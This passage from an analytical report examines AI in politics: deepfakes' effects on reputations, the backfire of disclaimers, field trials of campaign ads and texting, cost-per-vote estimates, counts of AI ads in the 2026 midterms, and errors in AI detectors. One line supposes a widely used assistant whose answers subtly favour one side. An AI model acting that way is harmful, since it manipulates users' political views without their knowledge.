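A clip may also keep affecting viewers' feelings after they learn it is fake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that someone who sees a public figure doing something bad "might still have negative emotions about them as a result". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) offers some indirect support. When people looked at labelled faces, the labels altered brain signals linked to judging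 and categorising a face, but not a later signal linked to emotion. The faces were not those of politicians caught in a scandal, so this only hints at how a voter might react to a deepfake.

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Hameleers and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a deepfake can harm a politician's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma ranting about immigrants. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that viewers found both videos much less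 believable than genuine ones but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma.

The fall was steepest among people who had liked the politician beforehand, partly because the others already had such low opinions. The fakes hurt the speaker but did not make viewers more sympathetic to the riot. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not improve the politicians' reputations. They seem to have worked better in another experimental study, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), whose subtitle describes the harm from deepfakes as "reducible" through fact-checks.

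Most of the damage to Pelosi and Buma had faded by the end of the week, which gives a sponsor another reason to save a deepfake for the final weekend. The videos had visible glitches, used voice actors, and made both politicians say wildly uncharacteristic things. A better and subtler fake would probably fool more people, but whether it would do more damage is less clear, since Pelosi's and Buma's ratings fell among viewers who were not fooled.

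### What a missing label suggests

A label on one clip can also affect how people judge clips without one. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. If a platform labels some false content, people may assume that it has checked the rest. Suppose voters see 100 clips, ten of which are fake, and the platform labels six of the fakes. Four fakes remain among the 94 unlabelled clips, so the chance that an unlabelled clip is fake falls from 10% to about 4%. Voters are right to trust the unlabelled clips more, but that added trust also extends to the four fakes.

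The problem is worse when sponsors have to label their own ads. Honest sponsors comply, but those who want to deceive have every reason not to, so the fakes without labels will tend to be the most harmful. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports evidence of growing non-disclosure in real campaigns and notes that nearly all the state laws requiring labels cover only "materially deceptive" uses. A voter who doesn't know this could easily take a missing label as proof that an ad contains no AI.

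Warnings can also make people too skeptical. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to say the video was fake. But it lowered their ratings of the official's guilt even when the footage was real, from 2.18 to 1.49. The researchers therefore recommend against using general warnings. Spearing and colleagues found that people who had read a specific warning also trusted the accompanying voiceover less.

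Warnings on some videos could lead voters to trust any video without one, or to distrust all video. Spearing and colleagues say there is evidence for both effects, but they could not test how a warning affects the next video because their participants saw only one. Both effects could occur at once in different voters, so an experiment that reported only the average might find no effect.

### What AI costs the sponsor

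Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a test of the disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require. Brennen's team at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional county commissioner candidates, some with a disclaimer and some without. The Michigan disclaimer stated that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and depicted something that did not occur. The Florida disclaimer stated only that generative AI had helped to create the video.

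In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said the results for attack ads surprised him. Without a disclaimer, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. With one, they thought less of the attacker, but their opinion of the target did not change. This suggests that a disclaimer hurts the sponsor without undoing the damage to the target. It might still protect candidates by discouraging rivals from making such ads.

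The effects were small, partly because many viewers missed the disclaimers. The effects appeared when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or had no clear party, probably because people already rated the other party's candidates so low. Effects on a candidate's own supporters could matter more than their size suggests, since campaigns use many of their ads to get supporters to vote and donate. The wording also mattered, as people who saw the Michigan disclaimer, which doesn't mention AI, tended to assume that someone had edited the video by conventional means.

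The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested AI disclaimers on two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one made without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some viewers saw the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval fell sharply as soon as the notice appeared, whether or not the ad contained any AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Larger type reduced trust further, while many viewers missed the smaller type, so sponsors who can choose the size have an incentive to keep it small.

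The association's members make political ads and would have to put these notices on them, so they have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm. The notice also used the word "manipulated", which would make most people suspicious of any ad. A study of commercial video ads with 900 Americans tested four ways of labelling AI and found no loss of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. People may mind AI less in commercial ads than in political ones, but the contrast also suggests that a neutral notice might hurt a campaign much less than the consultants fear.

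FiftyPlusOne drew a bolder conclusion from the consultants' study, suggesting that the AI song parody of Talarico might make voters more sceptical of its claims about him. The study measured reactions to a fictional candidate's ad but not beliefs about the person attacked, so it can't support that conclusion. Brennen's team did measure opinions of the target and found that the disclaimer didn't change them.

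Voters may also object to AI before they have seen any of its work, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found when Americans and Britons judged a description of campaign outreach. Each participant had named an issue they cared about, and the campaign described took the opposing side. The researchers independently varied whether the campaign wanted to inform people or persuade them, and whether it used a human or a chatbot. This 2×2 design separates dislike of AI from dislike of persuasion. The table shows how much each factor changed the average answer, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

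| Reaction to the described outreach | Persuading instead of informing: US / UK | AI instead of a human: US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Belief that it has a positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
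| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

People felt that persuasion threatened their freedom far more than AI did. AI lowered the organisation's reputation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, slightly more than persuasion did. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's interpretation, people resent being pushed to change their minds and, separately, think it is inappropriate for a machine to do political campaigning. The penalty for AI was generally larger among people who already considered AI risky.

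AI did not make open persuasion look even worse, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In the United Kingdom, it added less to several of the negative reactions when the campaign was openly trying to persuade, perhaps because people already thought less of the campaign. AI also made no detectable difference to whether people said they would take part, and Britons who usually avoid political conversations were more likely to say they would if the campaign used a chatbot. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot without losing willing participants but still damage its reputation.

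Nobody in the study talked to a chatbot. A conversation might win some people over or put them off further, depending on how well it went. The campaign also always took the opposite side from the participant, and supporters might be more forgiving. Disapproval may not stop persuasion either, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not it identified itself as AI.

FiftyPlusOne cites a May 2026 survey by Siena University and the *New York Times* in which 16% of registered US voters called AI mostly good and 35% called it mostly bad. In a Marist poll that March, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. These attitudes may help explain why disclaimers hurt sponsors, but the polls don't measure how many votes a sponsor loses by using AI.

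### Real footage that people dismiss as fake

A politician caught on camera can now claim that the recording is a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that politicians in their experiments gained support by calling real scandals fake, and not only among their own party's supporters. The tactic worked less well against video than against written reports, but it may work better against video as people learn how realistic fakes have become.

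Partisans sometimes reject real footage without a politician's encouragement. Barari and colleagues showed people a genuine recording of Barack Obama suggesting to Russia's president that a deal would be easier after the election, and 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats believed it was real. For a genuine clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Party affected how people judged real videos more than how they judged deepfakes.

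Dislike of a politician can also make people more careful. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested labels on real and fake videos of Joe Biden and found that people who disliked him were especially good at telling the real videos from the fake ones. The labels may explain the difference from Barari and colleagues' results, because they gave viewers something other than party loyalty to judge by.

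Wrongly labelling a real video as a deepfake is dangerous because it can weaken true evidence, though only partly, much as a correct warning only partly weakens a fake. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real bribery video was a deepfake, many believed it, and the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. Even so, about two-thirds of them still thought the official guilty because of what they had seen.

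## Field trials of real campaign advertising

In a field trial, a campaign or researchers randomly choose which voters will get real ads, letters or visits during an election, and leave the others alone. The chosen voters can throw a letter away, hear the other side's reply and forget the message before polling day, which people in survey experiments mostly can't. Most of these trials took place in the United States before AI-made ads were common.

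### Letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments and added nine original studies. The table gives the average effect on vote choice in the existing experiments, in percentage points.

| Election and timing | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
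| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact near a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is one in 175. The evidence is stronger for mail than for ads. Judging by the published margins of error, a single very precise mail experiment accounts for about 70% of the weight in the one-in-800 estimate. Only two of the trials behind it tested television ads and two tested online ads, each with a margin of error of roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

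Contact months before the election seems to work at first, especially when one noisy study is excluded from the average, but the effect disappears by election day. Campaigns have more effect on ballot measures, moving votes by about 3 points. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear too, although the confidence interval includes zero.

Their own nine studies are the closest precedent for campaign chatbots. Seven were randomised, and the other two compared trends over time. Canvassers from Working America asked voters which issue was most urgent for their families, then explained the candidates' records on it, much as a chatbot does. Face-to-face conversations held in the last two months before a general election had almost no effect on votes.

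Kalla and Broockman think this is because most voters know which party they prefer, and by autumn have already heard the arguments they will remember. A ballot measure has no party label to guide voters. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the result, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the experiment will contact the treatment and control groups equally.

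Campaigning persuaded voters in a few unusual cases. In one, the candidate knocked on doors in person. In others, a candidate held a particularly unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find voters who would object to it. Working America also ran early experiments to learn which voters were persuadable. Kalla and Broockman explained in a summary for campaigners that, in one state, this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

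### Real ads shown in surveys

Television ads are hard to randomise in the field because everyone in an area sees the same broadcast. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck instead used surveys to show people real ads during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance commercial. By election day, the researchers had run 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people.

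On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with a margin of error of about 0.04, or roughly 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. It changed how people intended to vote by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4, so the true effect could easily be zero. Participants had just watched the ad, and more than nine in ten remembered it, so the same ad probably has less effect on people who see it at home.

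Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effects hid large effects on particular people. Party made little difference, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Four of the weekly results for candidate ratings were large enough to look significant on their own, three of them in the wrong direction. They point out that a less patient team could easily have misled itself by publishing only those results and inventing a theory to explain them.

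Viewers' feelings about the parties affect how they rate candidates far more than an ad does. In *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues, 2026), 1,108 Americans rated the sponsoring candidate from 0 to 100 while watching ads from the 2020 presidential race. Democrats gave an average rating of 62.9 during Democratic ads and 26.8 during Republican ones. An ad that moves ratings by 1.2 points has an effect about one-thirtieth the size of that 36-point gap.

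Hewitt et al. (2024) found that differences in how persuasive campaign ads were were small but big enough to matter. The study analysed 146 experiments on 617 ads that campaigns had tested through a company called Swayable, whose clients included candidates in all eleven Senate races rated as toss-ups before the 2020 and 2022 elections. Generative AI offers campaigns a modest benefit by making it cheaper to produce more ads for such tests.

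### Whole campaigns on social media

In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a whole advertising campaign, in response to critics who say one extra leaflet is too small a dose for a field trial. Before the 2020 election, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states. It aimed the ads at persuadable voters who paid little attention to politics and withheld them from a random control group. The researchers compared about 1.7 million voters in the treatment group, who saw an average of 754 ads each, with 288,000 in the control group.

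The ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.24. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Donald Trump. That 0.7-point gap is only just distinguishable from zero. The gap was 1.0 points for early voting, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

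The campaign cost $4.46 per voter, according to the researchers' later *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. If every extra Biden leaner who turned out voted for Biden, and every Trump leaner who stayed at home would have voted for Trump, each vote gained or denied in those two groups cost about $1,300. The true cost per vote could be lower, because Aggarwal and colleagues could not see whether anyone switched sides. They conclude that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 is very unlikely to have changed turnout enough to decide that election.

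In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reversed the usual design by removing ads. For the last six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced every political ad in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with a non-political one. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

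Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations, trust in the election or feelings about Trump. The researchers could rule out a change in turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points. Removing only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own lists of people also had no detectable effect, except for one result on voting for Trump that was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

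However, only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of the ads campaigns ran, but much weaker evidence about how a persuasive ad would affect the other party's voters.

A finding of "no detectable effect" means the ads may have done nothing, but they may also have won votes cheaply. Among Facebook users who supported either party, the best estimate is that the ads gained their own party's candidate 2 net votes per 100 people, with a range from −0.2 to 4.2. (A person who switches from Trump to Biden counts as two net votes, because Trump loses one and Biden gains one.) At 2020 prices, that is 14 net votes per $1,000 spent, with a range from slightly below zero to 30. Allcott and colleagues compare this with an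 earlier estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television.

Smaller trials also found little or no effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital ads by precinct in a 2018 Florida congressional race and found a very small effect on the Democratic vote share. Three trials in *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reached many people from groups with low registration, and many of them engaged with the ads, but registrations did not rise.

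Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Allcott and colleagues converted the results of several trials into net votes per 1,000 ad showings. They estimated 0.35 for their own American trial, 0.9 for a conservative party's ads in Berlin's 2016 state election, and 23 for Facebook ads about incumbents' performance in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. None of the three estimates is clearly different from zero. A larger effect in Mexico would still make sense, because the ads there gave people information about local politicians that few could easily have found elsewhere.

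### Trials of AI ads and AI texting

As of early December 2026, no randomised field trial of AI-generated ads or AI texting in a real election is publicly known, though campaigns may have run some privately. The available numbers are counts of replies reported by the people selling or paying for the service.

Convos texted 1.1 million supposedly undecided Wisconsin voters on behalf of a group called Defend Our Courts and got about 10,000 replies, a rate of about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, which mentions no control group. Vector Political, another AI texting firm, had sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, also about 1%, according to OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). The firm also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. That rate may be higher because many responses were too short to count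 as conversations, or because people received several texts each.

A campaign could test a texting chatbot by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted and comparing turnout between the two groups, but the test would almost certainly not detect an effect. With 1.1 million voters on the list, the margin of error on the difference in turnout would be about 0.3 percentage points. If only one person in a hundred replies, the chatbot would have to raise turnout among those who reply by about 30 points for the effect to be detectable.

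Randomising after people reply would work better. Half of the 10,000 could get the persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one that only explains where and when to vote. People who don't answer texts would then no longer dilute the result, and the margin of error would be about 2 points. Vote choice would be harder to study than turnout, because the researchers would have to survey the same people again.

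### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Until someone runs such a trial, the best available substitute is arithmetic. The average change across an electorate is the share of people who talk with the AI, times how far each of them moves, times the fraction of that movement that lasts until the vote. Suppose 1% of a million adults have a conversation, each moves 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the change lasts:

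0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points

The 10 points and the 40% are in line with the laboratory results. The 1% is an assumption, but it is close to the reply rate in Wisconsin and to the response rate Chen and colleagues got by offering people $1 to chat. The table includes other values for the 1%, and a column for a 4-point effect, which is about what chatbots achieved with likely Trump voters in 2024.

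| Share of adults who talk with the AI | Lasting average shift if each moves 10 points | Lasting average shift if each moves 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.0016 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.8 |

As in Tappin's argument about exposure, the share of people reached matters most. The scenario in the bottom row would require something quite different from campaign texts, such as an assistant that half the country already uses and whose answers subtly favour one side.

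These numbers don't count votes. In the 1% example, 10,000 people become 4 points warmer towards a candidate. That may change the vote of someone who crosses the middle of the scale, from 48 to 52 for example, but not of someone who moves from 20 to 24. If the 10,000 were spread evenly along the scale, about 400 would cross the middle. But Americans' feelings about presidential candidates cluster at the two ends, and if the middle were only a fifth as crowded, about 80 would cross. Some of those people won't vote. A few hundred switches per million adults could decide a very close race, but hardly any races are that close.

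People can also act without changing their minds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiment, some chatbot strategies got people to sign but hardly changed support for the petition. A chatbot that moves attitudes by 0.04 points on average could therefore still help turn out supporters, though nobody has measured whether it does.

There is also reason to doubt the 10 points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, professional canvassers moved paid British participants by 6.9 points in text chats about policy. Working America's canvassers moved votes by about zero when they went door to door in the United States just before a general election. The people, topics and countries differ, and AI beat the canvassers by a wide margin in the contest, so this doesn't prove that chatbots will fail in the same way. But it suggests that they are much more likely to succeed with an unfamiliar ballot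 measure than in a presidential race.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimate a cost of $48 to $74 per supporter for a chatbot and $100 for a YouTube ad, but they count only 1% of the video's survey effect and all of the chatbot's. The table applies the same discount to both, starting from the 5-point effect that each had after five weeks. It also shows the results if a thousand ad showings cost $8.10, the top of the price range in Google's own data, instead of the $50 that campaign practitioners reported.

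| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video at $50 per thousand | Video at $8.10 per thousand | Chatbot at $3.68 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $16 | $7,360 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $1.16 | $526 |
| 100% | $1 | $0.16 | $74 |

If the laboratory effects of video ads and the chatbot are discounted equally, video easily outperforms the chatbot. The chatbot's discount should be smaller, since much of the discount on video is for people who look away, and someone typing replies is clearly paying attention. But both still need discounting for rival messages and unusually persuadable survey participants. To beat a $100 video ad, the chatbot has to keep at least 74% of its laboratory effect in the field, which would be remarkable for any form of campaigning.

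Field data can test the discount on video. If video kept 1% of its effect, 1,000 showings would win half a supporter, compared with seven if it kept 14%. Allcott and colleagues' Facebook trial found 0.35 net votes per 1,000 showings, or 0.93 with a narrower definition of presidential ads, and the upper ends of the two ranges are only about 0.7 and 1.9. Chen and colleagues' most pessimistic expert therefore seems to have been closer than the median one. The comparison is rough, because people can scroll past a Facebook ad and because supporting a tuition policy is easier than changing a vote. Still, it suggests that the 14% row overstates video's effect, and it gives no reason to think that row is more accurate for the chatbot.

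Estimates of the cost per vote of conventional advertising also vary widely. Allcott and colleagues' best estimates imply about $27 or $71 per net vote on Facebook, depending on which ads count as presidential, but the true cost could be far higher because the effect might be zero. They cite an estimate of $170 for television. Chen and colleagues' chatbot figures fall within that range, but they are costs per person who agreed with a policy in a survey, not per vote.

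Another weakness of the $53 cost that Chen and colleagues give for people recruited with a $1 payment is that it counts everyone who typed at least one message, although the typical participant in the survey experiment typed four. Counting only people who typed at least two raises the cost to about $73.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that showing the ad offering $1 to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. If the price per conversation held, this would cost around $4 million, a small sum for a presidential campaign. Spending more would add little, because nearly everyone willing to chat would already have done so. The estimate of 1.1 million conversations may be too high, because a university placed the ads and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

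## Counts of AI-generated ads in real elections

The best data on how much AI-generated advertising US campaigns run comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads. It found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 elections and $187 million in the 2026 midterms. The 2026 figure was still only about 1.6% of the more than $12 billion that AdImpact counted for political ads of every kind.

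### How the tally grew in 2026

| Tally | Ads found | Spending | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share from Democratic or liberal sponsors | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
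| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% (see below) | Not given | Not given |

The May figures are from Wesleyan Media Project (2026) and the September ones from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the October count covers ads in 34 states. The remaining ads in each tally came from independents and groups with no obvious party leaning.

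The post-election total is less well documented. Deck takes it from a report by Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, and does not say who did the counting. The total probably continues Wesleyan's series, because Deck says it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits a starting point just under $50,000.

Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is hard to reconcile with October's 81%. Even if every new ad had been Republican, reaching 90% would have taken about 200 more ads in three weeks, nearly doubling the total, while spending rose by little more than a third. The 90% is more likely a share of spending, since Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that Republicans already accounted for 88% of spending in October.

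Some of the growth during 2026 came from more thorough searching. In May the group called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis", and its staff had only just begun to check ads for AI themselves, so the 2024 figure may rest on a less thorough search. But better searching can't explain most of the jump from $50,000 to $187 million. Twenty of the 33 ads in the May tally had first appeared since the start of April.

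The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found that few campaigns were buying AI tools to reach voters in 2024. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy them only if the public never found out.

### The share of all advertising

The $137 million found by mid-October is about 1.4% of campaign ad spending for the cycle by one estimate and 2% by another. In late October, AdImpact put all campaign ad spending at more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) gave a total of just over $7 billion, presumably for a narrower set of races.

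*Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) overstates AI ads' share of all midterm ad spending by a factor of more than ten. It puts the share at nearly a quarter by dividing October's $137 million by $565 million, but the second figure dates from March and covers only House and Senate campaigns.

The $187 million is AdImpact's estimate of what sponsors paid to show ads that contain some AI-generated material, not of what they spent on AI itself. It includes the full amount spent showing an ad even if the ad has only one brief synthetic shot, like the Maryland one that Axios described. This overstates the role of AI, although the estimate understates it in several other ways.

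### How researchers find the ads

Wesleyan's researchers add an ad to the list if it carries a disclaimer about AI, if a news report or AdImpact has identified it as using AI, or if the group's own staff flagged it as probably using AI and the team confirmed this. They search broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital ads.

This works well for a video of a candidate doing something absurd, but badly for everything else. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said the group catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. Wilkins quotes his colleague Erika Franklin Fowler telling the *New York Times* that without a disclaimer on some ads "it would be hard to know that AI was there."

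AI-written scripts leave no visible trace. Greenwood reports that 83% of political professionals in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. This figure doesn't show how many ads AI helped to make, but the share must be far above 2%. The tally is best read as a minimum count of ads with visible or admitted AI.

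The total also leaves out unpaid posts, such as an image that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted in June. It appeared to show Talarico as a woman, and a check with Google's Gemini found that Google AI had made or edited most or all of it.

Earlier hand counts had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes several databases of AI election content built around the 2024 campaign. Four, including the writers' own, held fewer than 100 examples each a few months after the vote. A Purdue University database that also included posts by ordinary users held just under 500, going back to 2017.

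The search method also affects the disclaimer rate, which fell from 48% of ads in May to 27% in October. At first the group relied more heavily on searching for disclaimers, which finds only labelled ads. As its staff learned to recognise AI visuals, they added more unlabelled ads to the list, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that advertisers became more secretive. The percentages imply about 51 labelled ads in September and 59 in October, so only eight or nine of the 56 ads added in between had a label. The researchers are still much more likely to miss an unlabelled ad than a labelled one, so even 27% is probably too high for AI ads in general.

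Sponsors also spent more on unlabelled ads. In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, but those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one. Many sponsors of unlabelled ads broke no rule, because only 30 states require any kind of AI disclaimer and most of those laws cover only deceptive uses. Sponsors who can choose also have a reason to omit the disclaimer, because it lowered viewers' opinion of them in experiments.

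### What the ads show

Talarico was among the candidates opponents imitated most. In Ken Paxton's ad about the rewriting of Genesis, the AI-generated Talarico ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Talarico said of the ad, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." Reporters disagree about how much of it is invented. Dale Leal says the ad quotes things Talarico really said, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. They could both be right if the ad works real phrases into a mock scripture.

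Citizens for Sanity, the conservative group behind the song parody of Talarico, released six AI ads about him over several days in June. In one, he sweeps a doorstep at the border fence and rolls out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome", while tattooed men with guns cheer. Tuquero (2026) points out in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that Talarico had said the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door". His critics had often left out the lock when quoting him, and the ad used AI to illustrate that distortion. The group's AI ads had appeared on screens about 1.4 million times on Facebook by 22 June.

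Republican sponsors also targeted other Republicans. In Oklahoma, the group Make Oklahoma Great Again spent more than $200,000 on television time for an ad in which Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor, embraces an AI-generated Hillary Clinton while an AI-generated Donald Trump sulks nearby. The ad had no AI notice. An ad in the race for governor of Maine showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. During the Texas primary, Paxton paid for a 40-second clip of his Republican opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) describes the clip as obviously fabricated. Such ads suit primaries, where a picture of a rival hugging Clinton does damage that it wouldn't do in the general election.

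The best-documented Democratic examples are gentler. Jesse Jackson Jr.'s ad attacked nobody and restored a real supporter's voice. The suspiciously large crowd in Crockett's ad, which may not have been AI-generated, only made her look popular. Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat who ran as an independent in New York's general election for mayor, used AI on his own image. Three ads are too few to show that Democrats generally use AI more mildly.

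Voters may see little difference between using AI to fake an opponent and using it to imitate a campaign's own candidate. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to generating a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate.

By autumn some Democrats were campaigning against AI. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which Talarico walks among television sets playing the Republican ads and denies their claims one by one. Another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI."

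Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, attributes the party gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI, which makes their voters less likely to punish its use. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that Trump's frequent use of AI imagery had made it seem normal. Both explanations are plausible, but a tally that relies on spotting AI would also exaggerate the gap if Republicans mostly used it for eye-catching attack ads and Democrats used it for scripts and backgrounds.

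### What candidates publish themselves

Automated detection avoids relying on disclaimers and news stories. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber of the University of Washington ran detectors on candidates' websites, emails and X posts. Most of this material is not strictly advertising, since nobody pays to distribute it. The researchers also left out video, so their study barely overlaps with the Wesleyan tally.

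The researchers began with 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for Congress, state legislatures, governor, attorney general or mayor. They could not find a website or X account for many of them, so the samples are smaller, with website text from 6,511 candidates, images on X from 1,906 and emails from 289. They classified the text with Pangram, a commercial detector, and the images with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model.

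The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images. Among the text samples, the rate was highest for X posts (8.2%) and lowest for emails (3.7%). Campaigns almost never mentioned AI. One website had a notice that it contained AI-generated content, but the notice didn't specify which parts. The researchers inspected 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform.

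Independent evaluations have found that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI, so the text figure is reasonably credible, though less so for short posts on X. The image figure has a serious problem, as the researchers' own test of the detector shows.

### Working through the image detector's errors

The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, from an earlier study of posts about the 2024 presidential election. The model's labels matched the earlier study's 78.3% of the time. The researchers reported 5.2% false positives (real images labeled as AI) and 16.5% false negatives (AI images labeled as real).

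The false-positive rate of 5.2% is less tolerable than it sounds because these percentages are of all 340 images. The approximate image counts were as follows.

| | Model said AI | Model said real |
|---|---|---|
| 170 AI-generated images | 114 | 56 |
| 170 real images | 18 | 152 |

The model wrongly flagged 18 of the 170 real images as AI-generated, a false positive rate of a little over 10%. It missed 56 of the 170 AI images, about a third.

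Now suppose that no candidate had posted a single AI-generated image. A detector that misjudges 10% of real images would still have flagged about 11,000 of the 104,562. It actually flagged about 6,400. With *p* for the true share of AI images, the share flagged should be

0.67 × *p* + 0.104 × (1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to the observed 0.061 gives a true share of about −8%, which is impossible.

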